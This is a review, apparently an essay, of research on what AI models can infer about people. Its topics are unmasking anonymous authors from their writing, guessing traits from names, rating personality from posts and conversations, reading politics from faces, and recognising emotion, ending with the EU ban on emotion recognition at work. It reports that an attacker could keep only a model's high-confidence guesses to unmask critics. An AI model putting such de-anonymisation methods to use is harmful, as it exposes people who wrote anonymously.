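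Identification seems to depend on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. The researchers could not inspect that data, so they asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3. Fable identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people whose names it rated 3 and none by people whose names it rated 0. More computing time helped most when familiarity was between these extremes. For Reddit accounts that Fable rated as only slightly familiar, its identification rate rose from 8% at its lowest setting to 38% at its highest.

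The average of 31% also understates the risk to the people a model does recognise, because Fable's reported confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is correct. Across the public texts, it reported a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Somebody who wanted to unmask critics could use only those answers and ignore the rest.

It is less clear whether models can do this from style alone. Topic and cited papers can reveal a lot about who wrote a text. Among 1,559 published journal reviews, Fable named the reviewer for 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest. To see what style adds, Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite texts to disguise the style but keep the content. Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On 398 private reviews, mostly written by the researchers themselves,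 the accuracy of the two models they tested fell from about 41% to 15%. Style therefore seems to matter a good deal, particularly in the reviews, though rewriting may also blur some of the content. Rewriting is at best a partial defence, since the models still identified some authors.

The models' explanations do not establish how they recognise someone. Piper thought many of the reasons she got were nonsense, such as the claim that effective altruists famously love a film she had reviewed. Desai and colleagues had a model with web search check 5,414 factual claims in the explanations for ICML reviews, and it found support for 96% of them, though a true claim about a reviewer may not be the reason the model thought of that person.

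Their tests do help with the dispute on LessWrong. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, gave the right username for 17% of the Reddit comments, so whatever happened to Opus 4.8 did not last. Refusals also depend on how people reach the model. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the interface for software developers. In an early trial, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text they had written. Such leaks could explain some of the successes people report from their own accounts, though Piper got the same result on a friend's computer.

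### Movement and voice

People also recognise each other by the way they move. In a 1977 experiment by Cutting and Kozlowski, six participants watched recordings that showed only eight tracked objects attached to a person's body. They recognised their friends 38% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random guess among six people. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023), which recounts that experiment, extends the idea to virtual reality, where the equipment typically tracks only three points, the head and both hands. Its title implies that the motion of these points carries enough information to single out one person among 50,000, equivalent to about 16 yes-or-no answers.

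Recognising someone by movement or voice requires an earlier recording of that person. A stranger's walk or voice may suggest their age or sex, but it leads to a name only if someone has already stored a sample with the name attached. Authors who publish under their own names have in effect supplied named samples of their writing to every company that trains a model on the web, but few people have supplied named recordings of their walk.

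### What a name unlocks

An observer who knows someone's name can look up facts instead of inferring them. Education was one of the attributes that GPT-4 guessed worst from Reddit comments, but a LinkedIn profile lists it. If the name is wrong, though, the facts found under it will be wrong too. Anyone who trusted the agent's answers about the 25 misnamed Hacker News users would have attributed a stranger's career to each of them.

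Given a person's name, a model can also draw on what it learned in training. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) first tested eight models on 100 famous people. The larger models were over 90% precise on facts such as native language and date of birth, but usually wrong about net worth. In a second test, 303 ordinary EU residents entered their full names and chose characteristics for GPT-4o to guess. Its top guess was right 45% of the time. It did best on sex (94.4%), sexual orientation (82.9%) and native language (77.8%), and worst on height, weight and date of birth.

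GPT-4o probably guessed much of this rather than remembering it. A first name usually reveals someone's sex, and guessing that a person is straight is right most of the time. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on rare names (45.6%) than on common ones (50.0%), whereas memory should have made it more accurate on rare names, because fewer people share them. Accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for other facts, which points towards memory, but the facts people put online may also be easier to guess.

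Staufer and Morehouse doubt that GPT-4o was just giving the most common answer, because it also did well on less common traits, such as blue eyes. The design of their test weakens this argument. Participants had to enter the right answer first, and the tool then gave GPT-4o its first two letters to complete, along with 20 random pairs of letters. For someone with blue eyes, the pairs always included "bl" but never "br" for brown, because every random pair contained a vowel. The tool also measures the model's answers about "this person" and adjusts for them, which should remove some of the advantage. A test that gave the model only the name would be more convincing.

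## Personality and other lasting dispositions

Someone who knows a person's name can look up their job, but not how sociable or anxious they are. Most studies of lasting dispositions use the Big Five, a model of personality with five broad traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions). Each trait is a scale, and most people are near the middle, so few are simply "introverts" or "extraverts".

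Psychologists cannot observe a trait directly, so they usually ask people how well statements such as "is outgoing, sociable" describe them and combine the answers into a score. When a study reports that a model can infer extraversion, it usually means that the model can partly predict how people rate their own extraversion. If a man rates himself as patient but everyone who knows him disagrees, a model that predicts he is impatient will score worse than one that predicts he is patient.

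### Likes, posts and friends

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) inferred traits from the Facebook pages that about 58,000 American volunteers had "liked". They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages, then compressed the columns into 100 that captured which pages tend to attract the same people. They fitted a regression to nine-tenths of the volunteers and used it to predict the questionnaire scores of the rest.

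The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. Some of the clues had no obvious connection to what they predicted, such as liking curly fries, which was linked to high intelligence. Plain facts were much easier to predict, with an AUC of 0.93 for gender.

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a computer's judgements of volunteers' personalities, based on their Facebook likes, with those of people who knew them. The computer's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own questionnaire answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. Only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy, according to Stanford University (2015). The computer's judgements also predicted some life outcomes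 better than the volunteers' own answers did. This suggests that the questionnaire misses some aspects of personality, although likes may also directly reveal habits such as drinking.

By the same conversion as before, these correlations mean that the likes model would pick the higher scorer of two random people 69% of the time, and friends would do so 66% of the time. A correlation of 0.3, which is more typical of this research, corresponds to 60%.

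If a model's ratings correlate with neuroticism at 0.3, about a third of the people it places in the most neurotic fifth belong there, compared with a fifth of people picked at random. Like the depression screen, such ratings are a poor basis for decisions about one person, but they could help someone who sends messages to many people, if tailoring messages to personality works.

Unlike the likes model, which had to learn from thousands of people who had taken the questionnaire, a language model can guess a person's traits without any such examples. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked it to rate each user on the five traits. The average correlation with the users' own answers was 0.31, ranging from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33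 for openness. GPT-4 achieved much of this accuracy with just 20 updates per user.

Earlier methods did about as well. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for various kinds of social media data.

How GPT-4 compares with human judges is less clear. Peters and Matz had friends' ratings for 68 users, and these correlated with the users' own answers at 0.30 on average, about the same as for GPT-4's ratings. But the friends had answered only two questions per trait, which makes their ratings noisy. In an experiment with 155 Czechs, Derner and colleagues found that both the participants' partners and outside raters did better than GPT-4.

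GPT-4 may also have relied partly on stereotypes. Women described themselves as slightly more agreeable than men did, but GPT-4 rated them as much more agreeable. Gender stereotypes do not explain the whole result, because the correlations were about as high when men and women were analyzed separately.

### How a noisy questionnaire limits the score

Some of a model's apparent error comes from the questionnaire. People answer differently on different days, and a few questions cannot cover a whole trait. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Even perfect estimates of everyone's true level would correlate with the scores only at the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.92 when the reliability is 0.85.

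Dividing a measured correlation by this maximum gives an estimate of how well the inferences track the trait itself. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) made this correction in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, after giving GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts from 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Their questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and its reliability for openness was 0.42, so no model's ratings could have correlated with it above 0.65. The models' combined openness ratings correlated with it at 0.20, which becomes 0.31 when divided by 0.65. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.23 before the correction and from 0.18 to 0.31 after it.

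Correcting for a questionnaire's measurement error matters less when the questionnaire is more reliable. Peters and Matz used one with 100 questions. If its reliability was 0.85, the correction raises their average correlation only from 0.31 to 0.34, so most of the error came from GPT-4 rather than the questionnaire.

In the likes study, Kosinski and colleagues made the well-known claim that likes were roughly as informative about openness as the questionnaire, because likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 and people's scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.50. By the same arithmetic, if 0.50 is the reliability, likes correlate with openness itself at about 0.61 and the questionnaire does at 0.71. The two are fairly close partly because the questionnaire was poor, with 20 questions for all five traits.

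### Consistent ratings that are often wrong

Marengo and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Gemini agreed with each other far more than with the people they were rating. The correlations between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. Presumably both had learned similar ideas about how an extravert writes. If two chatbots give a user the same answer about a new colleague, their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right.

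Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found a similar pattern in transcripts of interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. One model gave nearly the same ratings each time the researchers repeated a request. But the highest correlation between any of the three main models' ratings and people's own answers was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and none exceeded 0.15 for any other trait. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help. The questionnaire had only ten questions, which probably lowered the correlations, but correcting for this would still leave the near-zero ones small.

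Results also depend heavily on the model, the text and the wording of the prompt. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked five models to judge from essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts whether the writer had each trait. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. Describing the traits in more detail made the models more likely to attribute them to everybody.

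A low average error can be misleading too. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three small open models answer a 60-question personality test as each of 125 Facebook users. After reading a user's posts, GPT-4 missed that user's openness score by an average of 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population. But two of the small models missed by an average of only 0.47 without reading any posts.

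They could do this because the users were an unusually open group, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that rates everyone as open will seldom be far off. GPT-4's average error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter, so the models did worst on some of the people whose personalities were most distinctive. These errors do not contradict Peters and Matz, since a model can rank people slightly better than chance and still get their scores wrong.

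### Asking instead of watching

Models do better when they can ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a University of Tartu study, 33 people each had 20 short conversations with a chatbot. Each conversation began with a question about everyday life, such as whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second copy of the model then read each person's 20 transcripts and rated their personality. The correlations between its ratings and people's scores on a 50-question test ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

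| What the judge had | Correlation with people's own answers | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, with a model trained on other users | 0.56 | 69% |
| Personal acquaintance (Facebook friends) | 0.49 | 66% |
| Status updates, GPT-4 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Two years of Italian posts, GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.13–0.23 | 54–57% |
| Interviews about recent experiences | 0.25 at best | 58% at best |
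| Twenty guided conversations | 0.38–0.58 | 62–70% |

The Tartu figures are very uncertain because the study had only 33 participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion and from 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness. The participants were mostly young, educated and comfortable with technology. They rated the chatbot's profiles as accurate as the questionnaire's, but people often accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves.

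Part of the correlation may also exist only because people describe themselves consistently. Asking whether someone would call a friend after a hard day is close to asking an extraversion question from a personality test, and the participants took the test after the conversations. The researchers call this kind of validation circular, because the test is also a self-report.

A larger study by Peters and colleagues, described in Di Cursi and colleagues' 2025 paper, compared asking and watching more directly. In it, 600 Americans talked to a chatbot that played one of several roles. When the chatbot had instructions to assess personality, the average correlation was about 0.45. The ratings were least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The assistant role is the closest to passive observation, because people who want help with a spreadsheet have little reason to mention their personal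 lives.

Zhu and colleagues' interviews show that asking people about their lives is not enough to infer a trait if the questions don't touch on it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested how much relevance matters by giving models different parts of people's earlier survey answers. The answers most relevant to the Big Five worked nearly as well as the full set, while a list of demographic facts worked much less well. A passive observer may therefore learn less about someone's conscientiousness from ten years of shopping lists than from a few messages about missed deadlines.

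### Simulated people

A digital twin is a language model given a large amount of information about one person and told to answer as that person would. The best-known examples come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper now includes results from Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered surveys, and the researchers tested whether the model could reproduce answers it had not seen.

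The simulations' correlations on the Big Five look very high, at 0.83 from the interviews and 0.86 from interviews and surveys together. (Matšenas and colleagues report 0.95 for the simulations, but that figure is how closely participants matched their own answers two weeks later.) The simulations' figures do not belong in the table above because they appear to describe how well a simulation reproduces the pattern of high and low scores within one person, and most people share much of that pattern. For example, people tend to rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Even a simulation that knew only demographic facts scored 0.73.

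The average error shows more clearly what the interviews added. The demographic simulation was off by 0.65 points on the same five-point scale, no better than predicting the sample's average for everyone. The two-hour interviews reduced the error to 0.57 and the combined data to 0.47, both still well above the 0.30 by which participants' scores differed when they repeated the questionnaire.

The interviews were more useful for predicting the opinions and circumstances covered by the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Accuracy rose from 60.4% with demographic facts to 69.4% with an interview. Participants agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The transcripts stated the answers to about 10% of the questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. For example, one participant mentioned being enrolled in school, so the model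 could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work.

Two further tests suggest how this might carry over to passive data. The Big Five correlation fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, and to 0.82 when they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries. The model evidently relied more on what people said than on how they said it. An inbox might contain similar material, and a model would not need all of it. But the participants had agreed to tell their life stories to an interviewer who asked follow-up questions, and Park and colleagues did not test whether ordinary messages would work as well.

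Even detailed knowledge of someone's personality may reveal little about their views on a particular subject. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built an AI twin of each person from their answers to more than 500 questions, 279 of them from personality tests. They then asked the people and their twins the questions from 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20, which is enough to predict which of two people will score higher 56% of the time.

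Twins given only 14 demographic facts reached 0.15. When scored on how close their answers were, the full twins did almost the same as the demographic ones (0.748 against 0.746, with random answers at 0.629). Most of what the twins got right could therefore have come from predicting what the average person, or the average person of a certain age and income, would say.

### The dispute over faces

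Political orientation can leave obvious traces, such as liking a candidate's page. Kosinski's later claim that it also shows in faces is much more controversial. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021) used profile photos of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. Face-recognition software converted each face into a list of numbers, and an algorithm learned to predict political orientation from those numbers. Given one liberal's face and one conservative's, the algorithm correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges.

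Demographics could explain some of this, because older people, men and white people in the United States are more often conservative. But when Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy fell only to 69%.

A profile photo also reflects choices the person made. In 2018, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell argued that makeup, glasses, facial hair and camera angle could explain how an earlier study by Wang and Kosinski inferred sexual orientation from dating photos, even if the faces themselves did not differ. The same explanation fits predictions of political orientation, since Kosinski himself found that liberals tended to face the camera more directly. He could measure pose and expression, but a million uncontrolled photos differ in many other ways, including hairstyle and lighting.

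Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang replied in 2024 with laboratory photos of 591 people, who wore black T-shirts, removed jewellery and makeup, pulled back their hair and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions still correlated with political orientation at 0.22, and human judges did about as well at 0.21. When the researchers applied the model to ordinary photos of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was about 0.13.

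The laboratory result makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to grooming and pose, but the remaining signal is weak. At a correlation of 0.22, the algorithm correctly identifies the more conservative of two random people 57% of the time. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 72%, because two random people may have nearly the same politics and the algorithm had far fewer faces to learn from. Weight, diet and time spent outdoors also affect a face and may differ between liberals and conservatives of the same age, gender and ethnicity, so the result does not show that political views are inborn or reflected in bone structure.

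The reason faces correlate with politics hardly matters to someone who only wants to know a stranger's politics, and a face is a poor guide to them. In the 2013 study, Facebook likes distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85.

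## Emotions and other passing states

A researcher who loses a personality questionnaire can repeat it next month and expect similar answers. That does not work for anger or boredom, which may last a few minutes and leave no trace except what the person remembers and what other people saw or filmed. (Sadness that goes on for weeks may be a symptom of depression, but depression is a diagnosis, and inferring it takes different evidence.)

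### Four meanings of "emotion recognition"

Suppose a man unwraps a jumper from his aunt and feels disappointed, but he smiles and thanks her, and she thinks he is delighted. A video of the scene ends up in a research dataset, where two of three annotators choose "joy" and the other chooses "surprise". The disappointment is the felt emotion, the smile is the expressed emotion, the aunt's impression is the perceived emotion, and "joy" is the label. Programs are usually scored against the label, so one that answers "joy" is marked correct even though the man felt disappointed.

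Developers train and test most systems on emotion labels chosen by annotators, because annotators are much easier to find than people who will report their feelings as they have them. In *EmoS*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,403 short clips, some from Chinese videos and some from the sitcom *Friends*, and had annotators sort them into six emotions and "neutral". A label on a *Friends* clip could count as correct even if the actor didn't feel that emotion.

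Google's Gemini 3 matched the labels about 61% of the time. Qwen 3, an Alibaba model, reached 70.3% after extra training on the dataset. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored about 35%. The three annotators all agreed on only 45% of the Chinese clips, and for 8% they gave three different answers.

Still photos give similar results. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on about 11,000 labelled faces. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.6%. Most models recognised happiness well, but nearly all failed on contempt. GPT-5 scored only 23%, largely because it answered "neutral" when a picture was blurry. A better camera might fix that, but a higher score would still only mean closer agreement with onlookers' labels.

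Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that psychologists have confused how faces move, how accurately observers infer feelings, and how observers react to a face regardless of what the person feels. Researchers have traditionally used posed faces, which cannot show how accurately observers infer feelings.

### The case against reading faces

The best-known criticism of emotion recognition is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), which examines the "common view" that people scowl when angry and smile when happy, so others can read the emotion from the face. Experiments usually measure how often angry people scowl, but an app that infers anger from a scowl depends on how often scowling people are angry. Barrett and colleagues argue that inferring an emotion from a facial movement is justified only if the movement is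 a reliable, specific, generalisable and valid sign of that emotion.

Reliability means that the expected movement usually accompanies the emotion. The review cites a meta-analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett put the figure for anger at about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019). In one study of judo winners, who were presumably happy, only 8 of 55 gave a full smile that reached the eyes, and all eight were interacting with somebody at the time.

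Faces still carry some information about emotion. The average correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of the expected facial expression was 0.31, about the same as GPT-4 achieved when it rated people's personalities from their Facebook posts.

Specificity means that a facial movement rarely occurs without the emotion it is supposed to express. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, and they can fake the smile that supposedly shows real happiness. Most studies did not count such false alarms, so Barrett and colleagues could not say how common they are.

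The missing number, how often people scowl when they are not angry, greatly affects how reliably a scowl indicates anger. Suppose a camera checks an office worker's face 1,000 times, the worker is angry on 40 of those occasions, and angry people scowl a quarter of the time, which gives 10 angry scowls. If the worker also scowls on 5% of the other 960 occasions, that adds 48 scowls without anger, and only 17% of all the scowls indicate anger. If the worker scowls on just 1% of those occasions, about half do.

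Generalisability means the pattern holds across situations and cultures. Western researchers associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see it as a threat. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional events. The evidence for universal expressions came mostly from asking people to match posed photos to a short list of words or stories, which inflates agreement. Participants have matched scowling faces to "determined" or "puzzled" when experimenters told stories about those states instead of anger.

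Validity is the hardest condition to meet, because a researcher needs an independent way to know that the person felt the emotion. In 1983, one team gave babies a biscuit, took it away and described the resulting scowls as anger. The babies might just as well have been confused, and members of the team later concluded that such facial movements show distress in general.

The argument is strongest on reliability. If people make the expected face in less than a quarter of emotional episodes, software that treats a blank face as a sign of calm will often be wrong. The argument on specificity, or whether a given expression indicates one emotion rather than others, rests mostly on missing data. The lack of data is a good reason not to sell employers software that infers anger from scowls, but it does not show that scowls are useless as one clue among several.

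### Adding what the face lacks

Few emotion researchers defend the simplest view of facial expressions, that they match six basic emotions one to one. In a reply described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy and other researchers agree that this view is wrong. They propose measuring the voice, head and body as well as the face, which could help distinguish an embarrassed smile from a happy one.

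There is also evidence that faces reveal more when researchers observe many of them. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos. Viewers' average expressions predicted their average feelings about each video very well, but individuals varied a lot. Averaging cancels out individual habits, such as frowning when interested or laughing when nervous. The average is therefore useful to a film studio testing a trailer, but little help to a manager who wants to know how one employee feels.

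Knowing the situation changes how people interpret a face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Raters judged the same photographs differently when they could also read the scenario. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

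*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) measured how much the situation helps in inferring emotions. People in the UK and Ireland supplied 7,200 of their social media posts with pictures. For each post, they described the event behind it, what they had felt about the event and what emotion the post expressed. Three strangers then guessed these answers for each of 1,440 posts.

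The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high. Individual readers scored 0.47 on the expressed emotion, and a model trained on other posts scored 0.51. When the researchers trained and tested the model on the writers' descriptions of events instead of the text of their posts, it scored 0.60. Readers also did better when they understood the event better, scoring 0.61 on the quarter of guesses where they understood it best and 0.34 on the quarter where they understood it least.

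The pictures added almost nothing once the model had the text, since it did just as well with random pictures. Readers agreed with each other (0.57) more than with the people they were judging, as did the two chatbots that rated Italians' personalities.

In about 10% of posts, the writer had expressed a different main emotion from the one they felt. On those posts, the readers' score for the expressed emotion fell by 0.25 and the model's by 0.21. Feeling and expression probably differ more in ordinary life, because participants were asked for events that had moved them and that they had chosen to post about.

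Sharing a writer's demographics helps people identify the writer's emotions more than being told those demographics helps language models. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to label 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored an F1 of 0.32, while those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Five language models together scored 0.40, and telling them the writer's demographics improved this only marginally.

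The models' lead came entirely from recall. They identified 50% of the emotions that authors had chosen, while the more similar annotators identified 29%, but for both groups only 38% of the emotions named were correct. The test is also harsh because it uses 28 categories, so confusing "annoyance" with "anger" counts as an error. The authors labelled what their posts expressed, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can identify what somebody feels.

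### Testing against the speaker's own feelings

A more direct test is to ask people how they feel and compare their answers with what a model infers. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) did this for speech, using scales for valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited). Rage and delight are both high in activation but at opposite ends of the valence scale.

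Their measure of agreement is the concordance correlation coefficient. With an ordinary correlation, a listener who thinks everyone is much more excited than they are can still score 1. The concordance version also penalises differences in average and spread:

CCC = 2*r*·*s*₁·*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their averages. A score of 1 means the ratings are identical, and a score around 0 means no agreement. If the ratings correlate perfectly and both have a standard deviation of 1, but their averages differ by 1, the score is 2/3.

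The researchers trained one voice model and two text models on podcast clips that strangers had rated. They also tried general-purpose language models without extra training. The main test used 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state right afterwards.

| Who or what judged the monologues | Agreement with speakers on activation | Agreement with speakers on valence |
|---|---|---|
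| Human listeners | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Voice model | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Text models | 0.05–0.08 | 0.31–0.32 |
| General-purpose language model (gpt-oss-20B) | 0.04 | 0.34 |

The voice model's activation ratings agreed with those of human listeners at 0.48, so it had learned something about how excited people sound to others. In these recordings, that had almost nothing to do with how excited the speakers said they were. Further training on speakers' own ratings from a second dataset raised the best score for predicting self-reported activation only to 0.13.

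That second dataset, which contains acted conversations, gave much better results. The voice model's ratings agreed with the speakers' self-ratings at 0.53 on activation and 0.42 on valence. Actors try to make emotions obvious, and these speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which put them partly in the position of an onlooker.

El-Tawil and colleagues then had gpt-oss-20B score how much the content of each passage mattered to the speaker, from 1 to 5. For passages it scored 5, its agreement with speakers on valence rose to 0.8 for the monologues and 0.7 for the acted conversations. At scores of 1 and 2, agreement fell to nearly zero for the monologues and about 0.25 for the conversations. They did not report activation in this comparison because it remained unreliable.

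An agreement of 0.8 is very high for this field, but the same model picked the passages and judged them, so it may have favoured passages whose mood was easy to identify. The researchers checked only a tenth of its importance scores, and only for obvious errors. The result is still plausible, because people probably say more about their feelings when the subject matters to them. If it is correct, a chatbot would be much better at telling whether a user feels good or bad during a conversation about a divorce than during one about a spreadsheet.

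A small study of live conversation also found that words were a better guide to people's feelings than faces. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, had 20 people aged 22 to 90 talk to a humanoid robot twice, for about five minutes each time, and then say how they felt. Face-reading software was right 23.8% of the time, against 16.7% for random guessing, even though the researchers left out feelings it had no label for. In five of the eight cases where people reported attention, it detected disgust. It also labelled calm people as angry, disgusted or sad. The researchers think people put on a serious face when they talk to a machine, whatever they feel.

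GPT-4 analysed the words and was right 45% of the time. Guessing happiness every time would have scored 35%, because people reported happiness after 14 of the 40 conversations. GPT-4 sometimes confused what people were talking about with how they felt. If someone cheerfully told a story about having been frightened, for example, it tended to conclude that they felt bad now. The face software was a small specialised network from 2022, so the study is weak evidence of how a current multimodal model would do with the same video.

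### Whether people know their own feelings

These comparisons assume that the speakers' reports are correct. Barrett and colleagues point out that people can have an emotion without noticing it, and that some struggle to put emotions into words. A model that disagrees with a speaker's report might therefore occasionally be right.

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, argue that rating scales miss part of what the brain does. They repeatedly showed a multimodal model three videos and asked which was the odd one out. They used about 7 million of its answers to build a map that placed emotionally similar videos close together. They built similar maps from ratings that people had given the same 2,180 videos, then tested which map best matched the brain activity of five people who had watched them in a scanner. The model's map matched best, even when compared with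 one that combined all the human ratings.

This is some evidence that a fixed list of emotions loses information, but it does not show that a model can judge a person's feelings better than that person can. The model judged videos and never observed a viewer. The researchers also calculated people's odd-one-out choices from earlier ratings instead of asking anyone to choose, so the comparison with humans was indirect. Some of the model's advantage was in brain areas that process vision, so its map may partly reflect what was on the screen rather than how anyone felt.

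No brain scan or blood test can establish what someone feels, because researchers have to ask people about their feelings to learn how to interpret the results. Self-report is therefore the best available standard, though the size of its errors is unknown.

### Pulse, gaze and pupils

A camera can also pick up bodily changes that people cannot easily control. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light, especially green light. The change is invisible to the eye, but software can average the colour of thousands of pixels on the forehead and cheeks, filter out slower changes in lighting and look for a regular rhythm. In *Remote plethysmographic imaging using ambient light* (2008), Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson showed that a consumer camera and ordinary lighting were enough to detect a pulse.

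If the person sits still in good light, a camera can usually measure heart rate to within a few beats per minute of a contact sensor. It is less accurate when the person moves or has dark skin, which reflects less of the useful light, and when video-call compression removes the faint colour changes the measurement relies on. Stress researchers often want the variation in the time between beats, which can be hundredths of a second. That is harder to measure with a camera that takes a frame every thirtieth of a second.

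Eye trackers measure where people look and how wide their pupils are. Laboratory devices shine infrared light at the eye and can usually locate a person's gaze to within about a degree. Webcam software is typically off by several degrees. At a normal distance from a screen, an error of four degrees is about 4 cm, so the software can identify which picture someone is looking at but not which word.

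Pupils widen with mental effort and excitement, usually by less than half a millimetre, while lighting can change their width by several millimetres. If a face 15 cm wide is 450 pixels wide in a webcam picture, a change of 0.3 mm is less than one pixel. Headsets with infrared cameras close to the eye can measure these changes much better.

Even perfect measurements would mostly reveal arousal (how worked up the body is), not which emotion the person has. *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation* (Bradley and colleagues, 2008) found that pupils widened for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no set of changes in heartbeat, breathing or sweating that reliably goes with one emotion. In anger, for instance, sweating can increase, decrease or stay the same.

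A pulse of 110 could come from fear, delight, strong coffee or a flight of stairs. If the person's calendar shows a job interview in ten minutes, nervousness becomes a good guess. But a model could have made much the same guess from the calendar alone.

### The European ban

The EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education since 2 February 2025. The reasons in its preamble closely follow Barrett and colleagues: such systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and do not generalise well. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

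The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission interprets these narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines, so an employer cannot use the medical exception to monitor staff for stress or burnout. The ban does not cover software that detects tired drivers, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions.

The guidelines apply the ban to job applicants as well as employees. The ban does not protect customers, so a call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger but not its employees' voices. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and generally requires organisations that use it to tell the people they analyse.

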